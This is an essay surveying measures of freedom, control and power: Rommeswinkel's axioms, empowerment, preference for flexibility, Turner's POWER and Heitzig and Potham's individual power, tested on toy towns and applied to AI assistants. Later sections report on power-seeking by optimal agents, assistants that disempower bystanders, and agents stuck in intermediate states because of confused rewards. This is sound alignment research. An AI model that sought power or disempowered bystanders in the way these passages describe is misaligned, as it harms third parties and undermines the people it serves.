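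- *Strategy Independence* concerns who makes a choice. Suppose she learns that genes, and not people's own decisions, determine whether they eat bitter vegetables. Whether she thinks this better or worse may not depend on whether genes also determine who smokes. This lets her evaluate the control that people have over different choices separately and add up the results.
- *Subprocess Monotonicity* requires that improving one part of a process improves the whole, so long as that part shares no outcomes with the rest. Without this proviso, a policy maker who disliked smoking would have to welcome replacing the choice between smoking and not smoking with a "choice" between not smoking and not smoking. Together with the additive form, this axiom leads to the logarithm in the formula for information.

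Rommeswinkel proves that, if each person has enough outcomes that matter to the policy maker, a ranking satisfies all six axioms exactly when it follows the sum

U = the sum over all roles i of [expected vᵢ(outcome) + dᵢ × I(strategy of i; outcome for i)].

The function vᵢ represents how good the policy maker thinks each outcome is for the person in role i, and the number dᵢ is the weight she gives to that person's control. A devout policy maker and a secular one will disagree about v, but they will calculate the same mutual information if they agree about what counts as a different outcome and how people behave. If the policy maker accepts Pattanaik and Xu's axiom of indifference between single-option sets, the valuation term is the same for every process and only control matters. The axioms don't require her to favour control, so an ascetic policy maker could make dᵢ negative and still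 agree with everyone else about how much control people have.

The measure adds up over successive choices. Suppose half of town B's residents choose the concert and half the fair, and those at the fair divide evenly between buying and selling. The choice of event contributes 1 bit. The choice at the fair is also 1 bit, but only half the residents make it, so it adds 0.5 bits, for a total of 1.5 bits.

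Unlike empowerment, this measure uses the frequencies with which people actually follow their strategies. Rommeswinkel shows why with the example of buses in Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. A driver would tell a black passenger to give up her seat to a white one. She could stand, or refuse and be arrested. Her action determined which of these happened, so her channel capacity is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit for a white passenger who could keep his seat or offer it to somebody. But hardly any black passengers refused, which lowers their score on Rommeswinkel's measure. If one in a hundred refused, and one in ten white passengers offered their seats, the measure applied to each group separately would be about 0.08 bits for the black passengers and 0.47 for the white ones.

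This apparent improvement depends on how many white passengers offered their seats. If only one in a hundred did, they would also score 0.08 bits, and it would be absurd to call them as unfree as people who kept quiet for fear of arrest. Rommeswinkel's own calculation treats "passenger" as one role and race as the result of a lottery, so it can reflect that how a ride went depended partly on race rather than on the passenger's strategy. But it gives no weight to the penalty being arrest. A prize for refusing would give the same number of bits if the frequencies were the same, and only the valuation term can reflect the difference.

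Because the measure relies on behaviour, it also depends on people's tastes. If everybody in town B loves the fair and nobody goes to the concert, the town scores 0 bits, just as it would if the council had banned the concert. Rommeswinkel accepts that an action nobody takes makes no difference. Policy makers then don't have to ask whether a passenger could have built her own bus, but the measure leaves out the loss of any option that people value but don't use.

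### Assistants that raise people's empowerment

Empowerment appeals to designers of AI assistants because it could let an assistant help someone without finding out what she wants. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, credit Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani with proposing in 2017 that artificial agents should empower their human users, but object that the measure has no clear connection to attaining goals. In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues built an assistant that estimated a person's empowerment from how much the final states of random simulated runs varied.

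*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) presents a method intended for more complicated environments. The assistant learns to make two predictions of later states, one using the person's current action and one without it. The difference between the predictions measures how much her action affects those states, and it serves as the assistant's reward. Like Rommeswinkel's measure, the method uses the person's actual behaviour instead of taking the maximum.

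They tested the assistant in a grid where it moved obstacles out of a simulated person's way, and in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. With two obstacles in the grid, it did about as well as Du's assistant. With more obstacles, it did much better, while Du's did worse than one that moved at random. In the most cramped of three Overcooked kitchens, it scored about 91, compared with 39 for an assistant that tried to infer the person's reward function and 69 for a random one. In the same order, the scores were 72, 60 and 59 in the second kitchen, and 8.4, 6.0 and 6.0 in the third. All the "people" were computer programs, so these results don't show that real people would welcome the help.

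Myers and colleagues also proved that, over a long enough horizon, their version of empowerment sets a lower limit on the average reward a person obtains. The proof assumes that the person's possible reward functions are spread evenly over all states of the world, so that no state is more likely to matter than another. Few people's aims are like this. In the paper's counterexample, a family that has a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages families from having children. The same problem arises when a monk takes a vow that limits his options.

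Helping one person can also reduce someone else's control. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), a user, a bystander and an assistant shared simulated five-by-five grids containing walls and boxes. One type of assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and another inferred the user's goal and helped her reach it. Neither received a reward for the bystander's empowerment. The experimenters measured empowerment three steps ahead, and counted the bystander as disempowered if he had less of it over the run than he would have had with an assistant acting at random. Each row of the table shows how often this happened in 100 randomly generated layouts.

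| What the assistant could do | Assistant maximising empowerment | Assistant inferring goals |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two types in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but those in the last two are too large to be. In one layout, an assistant maximising empowerment pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another, the assistant left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing him would not have helped the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander so often because his movements interfered with the user's progress. The empowerment-maximising assistant already treated his movements as random when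 calculating what the user could do, so it had less to gain by freezing him.

An obvious fix is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this with equal weights in 110 layouts. An assistant working only for the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Maximising the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those cases and made no significant difference in the others, but the user obtained less reward. Yang and colleagues note that there is no "ground truth" about whom to prioritise. Rommeswinkel's policy maker has to make the same decision when she sets the weights dᵢ. A measure can ignore what each person wants without settling how much one person's control matters compared with another's.

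### What someone has to decide first

The formula for empowerment contains no evaluative terms and doesn't favour concerts over pilgrimages. But someone must choose what S contains before empowerment can be calculated. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that if S includes only location sensors, empowerment measures only an agent's influence on its later location. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes this choice in the formula, as a matrix that selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control.

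Suppose a walker on the pilgrims' road in town A can either pray at the shrine or just rest there. If S records only where people are, this choice gives her 0 bits. If S also records prayers, it gives her 1 bit. A secular resident may think the first version of S is adequate, but a believer will say that it leaves out the walker's only important choice of the day.

Salge and colleagues could answer that S should contain whatever the agent's own senses register, so nobody else has to choose. This works reasonably well for a bacterium, which senses little, but people sense far too much. Suppose every resident of town B has a watch that shows seconds and can arrive at either event at any second of a particular hour. Each resident can then bring about 2 × 3,600 = 7,200 distinguishable results, or about 12.8 bits. If the council cancels the concert, they lose only 1 of those bits. A town with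 only a pilgrimage, whose residents have the same watches and can time their arrival in the same way, scores 11.8 bits, far more than town B without watches.

Empowerment treats a difference of one second like the difference between standing on a bus and going to jail. We could define the measure to ignore differences of a second, but this is the problem of individuation again, and the reason for ignoring them is that hardly anyone cares about them.

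Rommeswinkel calls this choice normative. He shows what can depend on it by using his measure to set an income tax. In his model economy, how much people work and consume depends on their tastes and on luck in how productive they are. Freedom is the degree to which their tastes determine what happens to them. If only differences in consumption count as different outcomes, a flat tax gives the most freedom. If only differences in labour count, a progressive tax can be best, especially when luck affects individuals more than the economy as a whole. If every combination of consumption and labour counts, the progressivity of the tax makes no difference. The tax a government would choose using this measure therefore depends on which differences it thinks are important.

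Someone must also choose the time horizon. Suppose an apprentice has to do as his master says for a year, while his brother can spend the year in any of four ways. Over one year, the apprentice has 0 bits and his brother has 2. In ten years, the apprentice will be able to take up any of eight trades and his brother only two, so the apprentice has 3 bits and his brother has 1. Which brother has more control depends on how far ahead we look, and people who disagree about prudence will disagree about how far that should be. Someone who believes that her choices today will affect what happens to her after death may object to any horizon that ends within this life.

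Abel and colleagues make a more general argument of this kind about agency, which they define roughly as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. On the account they adopt, a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer can't check any of these conditions without first making a choice that the system does not determine. They call the four choices together a *reference frame* and conclude that every measurement of agency depends on one.

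Measuring control also requires choosing a boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick may count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings. The same choice arises with the wool merchant's clerk, and whether a servant is an extension of his master is hardly a neutral question. If the merchant alone is the agent, he can be at the concert or the fair, which gives 1 bit. If he and his clerk count as one agent, each can be at either event, which makes four combinations and gives 2 bits.

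The condition about the source of action also carries over. To check it, an observer needs a model of what causes what, and the answer can change with the variables in the model. Calculating empowerment requires such a model too, because empowerment measures the effects of actions. The condition about goals does not carry over, since one can calculate empowerment without attributing a goal to the agent. The condition about adaptation does not carry over either, because the usual calculation considers sequences of actions fixed in advance, so a system that never adapts can still score highly. Measuring control therefore requires fewer of these choices than measuring agency does, although it also requires choosing a time horizon.

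A measure can depend on a frame without being partisan, as speed does. A seated train passenger is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the platform, but a physicist who knows the train's speed can convert one measurement into the other. No comparable rule converts a score based on location into one based on prayer, and the two scores can rank the towns in opposite orders. Abel and colleagues, who present their case as a philosophical argument and not a formal proof, say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. A council could draw lots to avoid favouring anyone on purpose, but it is much more likely to record attendance and ignore prayer because it thinks attendance matters more.

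## Averaging over many possible values

By the best-member measure, town B scores 8 with the secular resident's reward function and 1 with the believer's, so a council that uses the measure has to decide which resident's reward function is right. The council could avoid that decision by working out how well a person could do in each town under each reward function and averaging the two results for each town. Unlike empowerment, this average would give no weight to differences that nobody cares about, such as arriving one second later.

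### Preference for flexibility

The idea comes from work on how people choose when they don't yet know what they will want. In an example from Ahn and Sarver (2013), a diner is unsure whether she will prefer steak or salad. If she has to book a restaurant in the morning, she may prefer one that serves both to any that serves only one of them. The best-member measure can't represent this preference with any single reward function, because it always gives a menu with both dishes the same score as a menu with only the better one.

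Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, showed when we can describe such a person as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. Suppose that her ranking of option sets is complete and transitive, and that the list of options is finite. Two conditions are then enough:

- S ∪ T ≽ S for any sets S and T. Extra options never make a set worse.
- If S ∪ T ~ S, then S ∪ T ∪ U ~ S ∪ U for any set U. If adding soup to {steak} is worth nothing to the diner, adding soup to {steak, salad} is worth nothing either.

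A ranking meets both conditions if and only if there is a list of possible tastes, each with its own reward function Uᵢ, such that she ranks sets by

V(S) = the sum over all tastes i of [the largest Uᵢ(x) among the options x in S].

Checking that this formula meets the conditions is easy. Adding options to a set can't lower any of the maxima. If soup adds nothing to {steak}, then no taste on the list prefers soup to steak, so soup still adds nothing when salad is also on the menu. The harder part of the proof is constructing the tastes from the ranking.

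Many different measures have this form. With one taste on the list, V is the best-member measure. If the list has one taste for each option, giving that option 1 and every other option 0, then V(S) is the number of options in S, as in Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule. Which sets offer more freedom therefore depends mostly on the list of tastes and only a little on Kreps's conditions.

Using the maximum also assumes that the person makes the final choice herself once she knows her taste. Foster points out that if the option were chosen at random or by a mortal enemy, adding a new option could leave her worse off.

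According to *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom* (Sher, 2015), the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1995 that a model like this could serve as a model of freedom. In the abstract of *Freedom and Social Choice* (2006), Arrow says that he "mildly" supports the flexibility interpretation, and mentions observations from history and literature that complicate the value people tend to place on freedom.

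### Whose tastes are they?

In the simplest case, we average over tastes that the person herself might have later. The wool merchant's cousin dislikes music and plans to go to the fair. Suppose there is one chance in ten that she will change her mind and value the concert at 8 and the fair at 5. Cancelling the concert would then lower her average score by 0.1 × (8 − 5) = 0.3. This explains why she loses something when the council cancels an event she doesn't plan to attend, which the best-member measure could not explain. But on this measure she loses nothing if she is certain that she will never like music.

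This reading doesn't help the council rank the towns. Suppose the believer and the secular resident each think there is one chance in twenty that they will come to share the other's tastes. Town A then scores 9.55 for the believer and 1.45 for the secular resident, while town B scores 1.35 for her and 7.65 for him, so they still disagree, though slightly less than before.

The list can also stand for tastes that nobody can describe yet. Nehring (1999), in *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework*, suggests that uncertainty about future preferences may reflect "anticipated unforeseen contingencies". A person may keep her options open because she expects surprises, without knowing what they will be. This partly answers Sugden's complaint that measures of opportunity leave out original wants, since she can leave room for interests she can't name. But a council that wants to calculate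 a score has to put numbers on those interests, and it can't do that for an interest it hasn't thought of yet, such as an interest in milestones with lichens.

The list is hard to learn from behaviour, even for one person. In *Contingent preference for flexibility*, Sadowski (2013) explains that the standard models can't separate a person's tastes from her beliefs about which taste she will have. If we halve the probability of a taste and double its numbers, its contribution to the average stays the same. So an observer who sees only which restaurants she books can't tell whether she will often want salad a little or rarely want it a lot. Ahn and Sarver solve this by also using what she orders in the evening. If she correctly anticipates her later choices, their frequencies show how likely each taste is, and her bookings then show how much each one matters. But this method only compares one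 person's possible tastes with each other, so the council can't use it to learn whether the believer wants her pilgrimage more than the secular resident wants his concert.

Finally, the tastes can belong to different people, with one reward function for each resident. Sher stresses that adding up different people's interests requires value judgements, and thinks that comparing different possible states of one person may require them too.

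He also describes a close connection with Nehring and Puppe's measure of variety. The believer's taste adds 10 to any set that contains the pilgrimage and 1 to any other set of events. Two attributes give the same numbers: "is an event", with a weight of 1, and "is a pilgrimage", with a weight of 9. Nehring and Puppe showed that the two kinds of ranking are always equivalent in this way. But we justify the numbers differently. To use the flexibility version we need to know what people prefer, and to use the variety version we need to judge how important each attribute is to their freedom.

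Averaging over the tastes a person might really have gives no value to options she would never use. Sher imagines Ann, who is so loyal that she would never criticise her government, so the freedom to criticise it is worth nothing on this measure. Sher therefore allows access to some options to have value in itself, and proves that a weighted average of this value and the flexibility value has the same form as Kreps's formula. The result is the ranking of an imaginary person who might want to criticise the government. This person's tastes express somebody's view of which freedoms matter, rather than a forecast of what Ann will want.

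### Options that depend on other people

Kreps's diner chooses from a fixed menu, but a person's options often depend on what others do. Sher defines a person's *equilibrium menu* as the outcomes that person can achieve if everyone else behaves as they actually do, and applies the flexibility measure to that menu.

His example is a shared bicycle. If Ann owns the bicycle, she can ride wherever she likes. If it belongs to everybody and is missing a third of the time, her menu contains a lottery for each destination, with a 2/3 chance of going there and a 1/3 chance of staying at home. She can also choose to stay at home for certain. Suppose she is equally likely to want a trip to the market, worth 9 to her, or a trip to the lake, worth 6, and that staying at home is worth 0. Her average is 7.5 if she owns the bicycle and 5 if she shares it.

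In Sher's example, the chance that somebody else really wants the bicycle at the same time as Ann is only 1/6. The bicycle is missing more often than that because people who think they may need it soon keep it in their rooms. If they stopped, Ann's average would rise to 6.25, even though the rules of ownership hadn't changed. The measure therefore depends on how people behave as well as on what the law permits. To calculate it, we have to predict how other people will behave, which depends partly on how they expect Ann to behave.

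### Turner's measure of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, apply the same idea to an agent that makes many choices in succession. They wanted to know whether intelligent artificial agents would tend to seek power, and so needed a definition of power. They start from the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and represent each goal by a reward function R. A probability distribution over reward functions gives the weight of each. The power of an agent in state s is

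POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over all R of [V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is again the reward the agent can expect from the best policy, here for R and in total over all steps. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. A reward now counts in full, a reward one step later counts γ times as much, a reward two steps later γ² times as much, and so on. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent is already there and can no longer control it. The weights of the later steps, γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step. Otherwise, the total would tend to grow without limit as γ approached 1.

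Suppose a walker reaches a fork in the road. The left path leads to a cottage that she can never leave. The right path leads to an inn with a garden, and at every step she can stay where she is or move between the two. Each place has a reward drawn independently and uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9, so the weights of the later steps add up to 9.

- At the cottage, the average reward is 1/2. The later rewards come to 9 × 1/2 = 4.5, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives a power of 1/2.
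- At the inn, she can go to whichever place is better and stay there. The larger of two such draws is 2/3 on average, so the later rewards come to 9 × 2/3 = 6 and her power is 2/3.

Going right therefore gives her more power. Suppose instead that visitors may spend only one step at a time in the garden and must then return to the inn. If the garden is the better place, she can be there only every other step, and her power at the inn falls to about 0.59. Her empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because she can be in either place after any given number of steps. Turner and colleagues give similar examples to argue that power reflects control over the future better than empowerment does.

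They also object that empowerment requires an arbitrary time horizon. Power has no horizon, but γ plays a similar role, because choosing it still means deciding how much the future matters. The apprentice has only one way to spend his first year, and his brother has four. Suppose that from the second year the apprentice can take up any of eight trades and his brother either of two, and that we draw all the rewards as before. The apprentice then has more power than his brother only if γ is above about 0.57.

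The definition also assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. Every lottery player could follow the policy of buying the ticket that will win, but hardly anyone would say that players therefore have the power to win. Turner and colleagues, who give this example, so offer a second version that uses the policies an agent would actually find. With uniform rewards and γ close to 1, an agent that can reach any of five final states, and knows how, has a power of 5/6. If it doesn't know how to reach two of them, its power falls to 3/4, and if it acts at random, to 1/2.

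### Changing the weights and the scale

We can apply the measure to the feast day by treating each town as a state from which a resident goes to one event and stays there. A town's power is then the average of its best-member scores. With equal weight on the two residents' reward functions, town A scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 and town B scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 4.5.

| Weights and scale | Town A | Town B |
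|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| A quarter of the weight on the believer | 3.25 | 6.25 |
| Equal weights, secular numbers multiplied by ten | 10 | 40.5 |

Town A ranks higher only if the believer's weight is more than 7/16. Adding a third person can also reverse the result. The wool merchant gives the pilgrimage 0, the concert 2 and the fair 10. With equal weight on all three people, town A scores about 3.7 and town B about 6.3.

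Multiplying the secular resident's numbers by ten changes neither his preferences nor his own best-member ranking of the towns. But when we average his numbers with the believer's, multiplying his by anything above 9/7 (about 1.3) puts town B ahead. Changing the scale has the same effect on the ranking as changing the weights. For example, multiplying his numbers by three gives the same ranking as giving him three quarters of the weight.

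We can't learn which scale is right from his behaviour, because he would make the same choices with all of them. The believer may think that salvation is at stake on the pilgrims' road and that the pilgrimage should be valued at ten thousand. If the council accepts that number, town A ranks higher even if she has only one hundredth of the weight. If the council rejects it, it has decided that her religion matters less than she says.

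Averaging is therefore value-free if the weights and scales are already given, since only arithmetic remains, but not if someone has to choose them. Averaging improves on a single true reward function in one respect, because it can give every resident's values some weight. But a council that favours the concert can still choose weights and scales that produce the ranking it wants, without saying that concerts are better than pilgrimages.

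### Searching for neutral weights

One proposal is to give every reward function the same weight, but this requires deciding whether to count people or outlooks equally. If each person counts equally, the ranking of the towns depends on who lives there, and a small influx of new residents could reverse it. If each outlook counts equally, the ranking depends on how we divide outlooks. Suppose the believers split into two churches that both give the pilgrimage 10, while the secular outlook stays whole. Town A then scores 7 and town B about 3.3. If the secular outlook splits in two instead, town A scores 4 and town B about 5.7.

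We could ignore what people actually value and draw a reward for each state independently from the same distribution, as with the walker. Turner and colleagues call the uniform version the "maximum-entropy" distribution, which suggests that it assumes nothing. The largest of n uniform draws between 0 and 1 averages n/(n + 1), so town A, with one option, scores 1/2 and town B, with two, scores 2/3. For simple option sets like these, power gives the same ranking as counting and has the same problems. If the priest divides the pilgrimage into four rites, town A's score rises to 4/5. If town B adds an afternoon in the stocks, its score rises to 3/4, because under a uniform distribution the stocks are as likely as the concert to be the best option.

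Changing the shape of the distribution would not help. Whenever we draw the rewards independently from the same distribution, an extra option raises the average of the largest reward, unless the rewards never vary. The trouble comes from assuming that we should treat all the states alike, which is close to Pattanaik and Xu's axiom of indifference between single-option sets.

A second proposal is to stretch or shrink each person's numbers until their scales are comparable. The council could do this in several ways. Here are the results of three of them, with equal weights.

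| How to adjust each resident's numbers | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst event 0, best event 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Numbers add up to 1 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Average 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

Depending on the method, the towns tie, town A wins, or town B wins. The first method also depends on events that neither town offers. Suppose both residents learn of an opera in the capital, worth 15 to the secular resident and 1 to the believer. The concert is now only halfway up his scale, so town B's score falls to 0.25 and town A wins. Each method also has ethical implications. Setting everybody's best event to 1 implies that the believer's pilgrimage and the secular resident's favourite event matter equally, which the believer denies. A council might have good democratic reasons to treat the two residents equally anyway, but those reasons concern how to treat citizens, not how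 much each has at stake.

A more ambitious defence avoids the need to choose a distribution. Turner and colleagues prove results that hold for "most" distributions, in a special sense. For any distribution whose rewards are bounded, they consider all the ways of rearranging which states receive which rewards, and compare the power of two states under each rearrangement. If the options at the first state include a copy of the options at the second, once we rename the states, then at least as many rearrangements give more power to the first state as give more to the second.

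Town B's options include a copy of town A's, with the pilgrimage renamed "concert". The secular resident's numbers are 1, 8 and 5, and we can assign them to the three events in six ways. Town A does better only if the pilgrimage receives the 8, which happens in two of the six, and town B does better in the other four. The believer's numbers have three different arrangements, and town B does better in two of them. If we rearrange the equally weighted pair of reward functions, which originally ranked town A higher, town B does better in four of the six arrangements.

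The theorem is correct and assumes nothing about which event is best. The believer can still ask why the rearrangements should get equal weight. One of them moves the 10 from her pilgrimage to the fair, and no religion she knows of holds that view. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to give an agent a good reward function, not an arbitrary one. Equal weights may be a reasonable starting point for them, because they want to know what an agent would tend to do when little is known about its goals. But the council knows a good deal about what its residents value, and it would have to ignore this knowledge to weight the rearrangements equally.

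It could instead keep only the comparisons on which every view agrees, but the residents do not agree about these two towns.

### Using the average as an aim

Even someone who accepts the weights might hesitate to tell an assistant to maximise a person's power. Options are useful mainly because people eventually use them, and an assistant that treats options as the goal may not let anybody use them. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a related mistake, in which a designer confuses the reward of a state with its optimal value, meaning the reward it allows an agent to obtain later.

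Their example has three states. The agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with only a small probability ε. If it succeeds, it reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on. If it moves on, it reaches the final goal, collects a large reward M, and returns to the common state.

Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. A full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, so an agent that keeps going round earns 99/102, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer notices that the intermediate state leads to the goal, and sets the reward for that state to 5 instead of −1. Under the designer's reward function, going round earns 105/102, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5, so the agent stays there and never reaches the goal. Under the true reward function, it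 earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues call a reward function confused to degree β if, apart from its scale and zero point, it equals (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the optimal value. They prove that in this example, for any fixed β > 0, every policy that maximises the confused reward earns −1 per step once M is large enough and ε small enough. They also show how the confusion can arise when a system learns rewards from people's choices. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of someone who prefers a robot's step towards a treasure to a step away from it. A common learning method assumes that she likes the step itself. If people compare single steps from the same state by where they lead, and the comparisons connect all the states, then with unlimited data the method learns the optimal value function, plus a constant, instead of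 the reward.

The first of these results covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to be more widespread when high-reward states are hard to revisit and states with low reward but high value are easy to revisit, but they have not proved it. They mention a real case from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed the ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top.

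None of this shows that averaging is a bad way to measure power, since the theorems concern one true reward function rather than an average over many. But a similar failure is easy to construct. Suppose the believer stands at a crossroads from which she can reach all three events, and stays at whichever one she chooses. With equal weight on the two residents' reward functions, her power is (10 + 8)/2 = 9 at the crossroads, 5.5 at the shrine and 4.5 at the concert. An assistant that received her power as its reward at every step would try to keep her at the crossroads all day, and she would never reach the shrine even though the assistant measured her power correctly.

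The move that gives an agent more power can even be the worse choice for most goals. In another example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can go to a place that gives access to three final states, or take a more direct route to a place that gives access to only two. With uniform rewards, its power is 3/4 at the first place and 2/3 at the second, but the direct route is best for two thirds of reward functions.

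One remedy is to stop treating the average as the goal once a person knows what she wants. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes an assistant that doesn't know its objective at first but will learn it from a human. Until then, it plans for the best average result over a range of plausible objectives. Such an assistant would bring the believer to the crossroads, then take her to the shrine as soon as she asked. This is much closer to Kreps's diner, who wants a long menu in the morning so that she can eat well in the evening.

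Turner also uses the average for a more limited purpose. His method, *attainable utility preservation*, rewards an agent for its assigned task and penalizes it for changing its ability to achieve other goals. In simple simulated worlds, this made the agent more careful about side effects even when the other goals were random. The choice of values may matter less here because breaking something tends to interfere with many goals at once. Random goals help much less in comparing the two towns, since each offers something the other lacks.

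## Counting the goals a person can attain

Averaging rewards requires a common scale, and nothing the secular resident does can show whether his concert is worth 8 or 80. Goals avoid this problem because a goal is a set of states, which a person either reaches or does not. The chance that the believer will make her pilgrimage lies between 0 and 1, however much she cares about it. Heitzig and Potham (2025) built a measure of a person's power from such chances in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They revised it in August 2026 and derived most of its form from axioms. They want an artificial agent, which they call the robot, to protect and increase people's power without forming any belief about what a particular person wants.

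### From goals to bits

The calculation begins with a list of goals that a person might have. For each goal g on the list, her *capability* C(s, g) in state s is

- 1 if s already belongs to g;
- 0 if s is a final state outside g;
- otherwise, γ times the average of C(s′, g) over the states s′ that might come next.

Applying the rule repeatedly shows that capability is the probability that she will reach the goal, discounted more the longer it takes. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, a goal that she will certainly reach in ten steps has a capability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. This is about the same as the capability of a goal that she has a nine-in-ten chance of reaching immediately.

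The robot predicts which states might come next using a model of how she would behave if she were pursuing g. The model can include her habits, mistakes and ignorance. A lottery player who doesn't know the winning ticket therefore has only the small capability that comes from guessing, whereas under Turner and colleagues' main definition she had the power to win.

Her *individual power* combines her capabilities for all the goals:

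I(s) = log₂ (the sum of C(s, g)^ζ over all goals g on the list),

where the exponent ζ is greater than 1. If she can attain any of k goals for certain and without delay, her power is log₂ k bits. Suppose instead that she has two goals, each with a capability of 0.9, and that ζ is 2. The sum is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, which gives about 0.70 bits.

This example leaves out the term for a goal the person has already attained. In the 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to at least one goal, so she has always attained something and her power can't fall below zero. If standing in the town square is a goal and she is there, the sum rises to 2.62 and her power to 1.39 bits. Heitzig and Potham drop this requirement when they compare their measure with empowerment. The examples below drop it too, and they ignore discounting unless stated otherwise.

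If the three events of the feast day are the goals, town A scores 0 bits and town B scores 1 bit with good buses, for both the believer and the secular resident. The measure also deals well with Berlin's contented slave, who can serve his master but can't leave. He scores 0 bits, and his score doesn't change when he stops wanting to leave, because leaving stays on the list of goals.

### How individual power differs from empowerment

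With the unreliable buses, the capabilities in town B are 1 for the fair and 0.5 for the concert. The score is log₂ (1 + 0.25), or about 0.32 bits. This happens to equal the town's empowerment, which is the most information that a resident's actions can carry into later states, but the two measures usually differ. The table shows four cases in which a person aims for one of two goals.

| What happens | Empowerment, in bits | Individual power with ζ = 2, in bits |
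|---|---|---|
| She succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise gets the other goal | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| She succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise visibly gets neither | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| She must choose between two reliable buses without knowing which goes where | 0 or 1 | −1 |
| Someone has swapped the signs on two reliable buses, and she trusts the signs | 1 | −∞ |

Empowerment is lower in the first case than in the second because an observer who sees the result can mistake a failure for a success at something else. Individual power is the same in both, since it depends only on how often she gets what she aims for. With the unmarked buses, her empowerment depends on whether the calculation accounts for her ignorance. Her power is log₂ (0.25 + 0.25) = −1 bit, because she attains each goal only half the time. Correct signs on the buses would raise it to 1 bit. If the signs are wrong, she never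 gets where she wants to go, even though her choice of bus still determines where she ends up.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that if a person's goals don't overlap, high individual power guarantees a certain minimum of empowerment, because someone who reliably gets what she aims for must be influencing what happens. High empowerment, however, doesn't guarantee any individual power. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three moves, and a robot decides which of two panels responds to her. One panel has seven switches that have nothing to do with her goals. At each move she can flip one switch or do nothing, so she can produce 8³ = 512 different histories, which is 9 bits of empowerment. The other panel lets her go to any of the four goals at any of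 the three moves, or to none of them, which makes only 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore give her the switches, and she couldn't reach any of her goals.

Such extreme cases may be rare. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, and treated every outcome as a goal. The average rank correlation between empowerment and individual power was 0.58, so the two measures ranked roughly four out of five pairs of states in the same order.

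The panel with the switches looks worthless only because no goal on the list involves a switch. Someone who wanted to leave the switches in a pretty pattern would choose that panel. Individual power is therefore a better measure than empowerment if the list of goals is good.

### Which axioms take a side?

Some of Heitzig and Potham's axioms are structural and only fix the form of the calculation. Others are normative, because accepting them means taking a view about which differences between people's situations matter. Heitzig and Potham don't sort their axioms this way, but the distinction shows where the measure could lose its neutrality.

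Their axioms for capability are mostly structural, such as the requirement that capability be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach. But one axiom makes capability depend only on how likely each course of events is. A concert that the mayor could cancel at will, but never does, then counts the same as one that a charter protects, and republican theorists of freedom reject this. Another axiom requires an unattained goal to count for less than an attained one, even if it is certain to be attained, on the grounds that goals can become irrelevant over time. A believer whose goal is salvation after death may not accept that this goal can become irrelevant.

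The table lists the main axioms for combining goals and people.

| Axiom | What it requires | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality between goals | Exchanging the capabilities of two goals changes nothing | Normative |
| Independence | A goal that is equally attainable in two situations does not affect which ranks higher | Mostly structural |
| Unreachable goals | Adding a goal that the person cannot attain changes nothing | Mostly structural |
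| Reliability preference | Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power | Normative |
| Delay invariance | Multiplying all capabilities by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged | Structural |
| Additivity | Power in two unconnected areas of life adds up | Structural |
| Anonymity | Exchanging two people's power changes nothing | Normative |
| Inequality aversion | Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one increases the total | Normative |

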